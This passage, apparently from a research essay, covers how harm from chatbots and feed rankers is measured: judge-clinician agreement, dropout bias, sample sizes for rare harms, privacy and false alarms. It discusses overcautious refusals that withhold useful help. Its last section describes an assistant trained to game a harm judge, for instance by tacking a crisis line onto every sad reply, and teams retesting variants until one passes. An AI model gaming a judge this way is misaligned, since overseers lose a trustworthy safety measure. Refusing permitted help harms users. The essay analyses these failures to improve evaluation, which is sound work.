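The studies used different statistics, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but in three of the four the judge agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. This was easier to achieve for suicide risk and ImpactBench, where the judge was compared with the experts' majority view, which removes some of their individual errors. Disagreement between experts also limits how well any judge can do. If two clinicians' ratings have a correlation of 0.41, even a judge that matched their shared view perfectly would typically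 have a correlation of only about 0.64 with either one.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. In the suicide study, clinicians most often split when one rated a reply as best practice and another saw a high potential for harm. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on teenagers' mental health, agreement among three clinicians was 0.55, partly because they differed on when a criterion applied.

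Raw agreement percentages can overstate how well a judge detects harm. *K-Bench* (2026), another mental health test, reports that its judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items. If a behaviour were absent from 90% of conversations, a judge that always answered "absent" would be right 90% of the time but miss every case. Developers should therefore measure what share of harmful cases a judge catches. In the suicide study, four judges caught 77% to 85% of the instances that clinicians rated potentially very harmful.

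Scoring warmth and safety separately helps keep a kind tone from hiding a missed danger. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) uses two scores for care and four for safety, including one for recognising risk. Agreement between its judge and human raters was moderate, with values above 0.65.

But all these checks compare one reading of a transcript with another. They are good evidence that a judge applies the rules much as clinicians would, but not that people who talk to a low-scoring chatbot end up worse off. MIT Media Lab says its scores are not direct measures of effects on users.

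### Measuring what happens to people

Randomised experiments are the best way to find out whether users end up worse off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension left a control group's feeds unchanged and altered everyone else's in one of five ways, such as by adding reliable news. The main aim was to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties.

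Hostility fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations, with no detectable effect on well-being. But people's reported experiences on social media got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly among those who saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Usage was not a clear sign of this harm, since time on Facebook and Reddit fell while time on X rose. The researchers detected it because they had asked about experiences as well as hostility, and an experiment can't detect harms that nobody chose to measure.

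People also drop out of long studies. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants over two to three weeks. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, although they found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached only 37.1% of them about a year later. It found that lasting companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, but it didn't randomly assign people to use chatbots, so the lower well-being may have come first.

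Dropout can hide a large share of the harm. Suppose a product harms 100 of 1,000 users, and 20% of the harmed users answer the final survey, compared with 40% of the rest. The company hears from 20 harmed users and 360 others, so the survey shows a harm rate of 5.3% when the true rate is 10%. The researchers who followed the Character.AI users applied a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

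### Detecting rare harm

Even a study with no dropout would need to be enormous to detect a rare harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users suffers severe harm with the current version of an assistant, and 1.5 in 10,000 would with a new one. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

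The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00015, n is about 784,000 per group, or nearly 1.6 million people in total. On average, there would be 78 cases in one group and 118 in the other. A study the size of the one by Stray and colleagues would have about one case on average. Yet if 100 million people used the assistant, the new version would severely harm 5,000 more of them.

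The largest companies have enough users for this experiment, but they usually can't observe the outcome, because a chat log doesn't record whether someone went to hospital. If a company relied on a survey that only 22% of people completed, it would have to start with about 3.5 million users in each group. The test also raises an ethical problem, because it would severely harm about 40 more people if the new version is worse. The company should therefore check results as they arrive, using a statistical method that allows for repeated checks, and stop early if harm is clearly rising.

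A rise in a milder, more common harm is easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 people per group. But a company can learn about severe harm this way only if the two rise together, and a warmer chatbot might reduce everyday sadness while making a few people dangerously dependent. The company could also study people at higher risk, if it could identify them. If severe harm were 20 times as common among them, detecting the same 50% rise would take about 39,000 people per group.

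A small test that finds no harm is only weak evidence that harm is rare. As a rule of thumb, if none of n people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. None of the 2,302 participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported seeing harmful or distressing content, which is compatible with a rate of 13 in 10,000. Researchers can easily run many simulated conversations, but they often spread them over many behaviours. ImpactBench tests each behaviour in six conversations per model. If these were a random sample of all conversations, a model that passed all six could still fail up to 39% of the time.

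### Paternalism, privacy and false alarms

A critic could object that a company that adjusts its product to prevent harm is deciding how other people should live. Someone in a low mood may want a bleak film and find it more comforting than a cheerful one. Every ranking already reflects somebody's choices, but that doesn't give the company permission to override the user's. The objection is weaker when the user doesn't know a relevant fact. Someone cleaning a bathroom doesn't want to breathe chlorine gas, so a warning helps them do what they already meant to do. The objection is strongest when the user knows the risk and accepts it, such as someone who wants to open a restaurant despite understanding that most new ones struggle.

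A company that measures harm can act on it without overriding users' choices. It could tell users about a risk, offer them a setting, or change only the default. RankAid could ask people whether they want a gentler feed during a bad week. Some people in a crisis would refuse or never see the question, so this would protect fewer of them than an automatic change. A company that respects users' choices has to accept some loss of protection.

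The most precise safeguards need the most sensitive information, which makes privacy harder to protect. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that another system works out each user's vulnerability, for example by analysing what they write. The company would then hold a suicide-risk score for every user, which could do serious harm if it leaked or an advertiser got access to it. The company could instead calculate the score on the user's own phone and never collect it. It could also give everyone the same protection, such as a warning about eating disorders at the top of weight-loss advice, which requires no information about the reader. For research, it could ask volunteers to share their health records, though people who agree may differ from those who don't.

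False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose 1% of users are in a crisis, and a system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it flags 90 people in a crisis and 495 who aren't, so about 85% of its alarms are false. In a film recommender, false alarms mean that some people see *Toy Story* when they wanted a thriller, but in an assistant, one could mean refusing to tell a parent how much paracetamol is safe for a child.

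A refusal can itself harm a user. In the invented example, version C gives 140 fewer useful answers than version B and prevents one harmful answer. If one in 100 of those missing answers would have prevented an equally serious harm, C causes 1.4 harms by withholding answers for every one it prevents. A harm score that counts only bad answers would still rank C first. MIT Media Lab found that models did poorly at avoiding harmful behaviour on physical health, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medication without a clinician. Marking models down for this may be right when the user can see a doctor tomorrow, but it is much less clearly right when the user can't afford one. A fair test would also include questions where refusing to answer puts the user in danger.

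### When the harm score becomes the target

Developers can also optimise a harm score until it stops measuring harm. If a judge checks whether a reply mentions a crisis line, training may teach the assistant to mention one in every reply to a sad message, and users may learn to skip it. Bentley and colleagues partly guard against this by marking down replies that are robotic, repetitive or poorly targeted, but their judges still missed at least 15% of the potentially very harmful ratings. Training an assistant to satisfy one of those judges would not penalise the mistakes the judge misses, and could make them more common.

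Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model to evaluate itself, and suggest pooling the results of several judges. Pooling helps if the judges make different mistakes. Developers can also keep one judge and one set of test conversations out of training, and compare the scores they give with those from the judge and conversations used in training. If the assistant improves on the test used in training but not on the one kept out, it has probably just learned to do well on that particular test.

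A team can game a limit on harmful answers without training on it at all. A version that gives 3 harmful answers per 1,000 has a 42% chance of passing a test of 1,000 answers that allows at most 2 harmful ones. If the team tests five slightly different versions that are no safer, the chance that at least one passes rises to 94%. An outside auditor could prevent this by recording every attempt and using a larger set of new questions to retest the version that passes.
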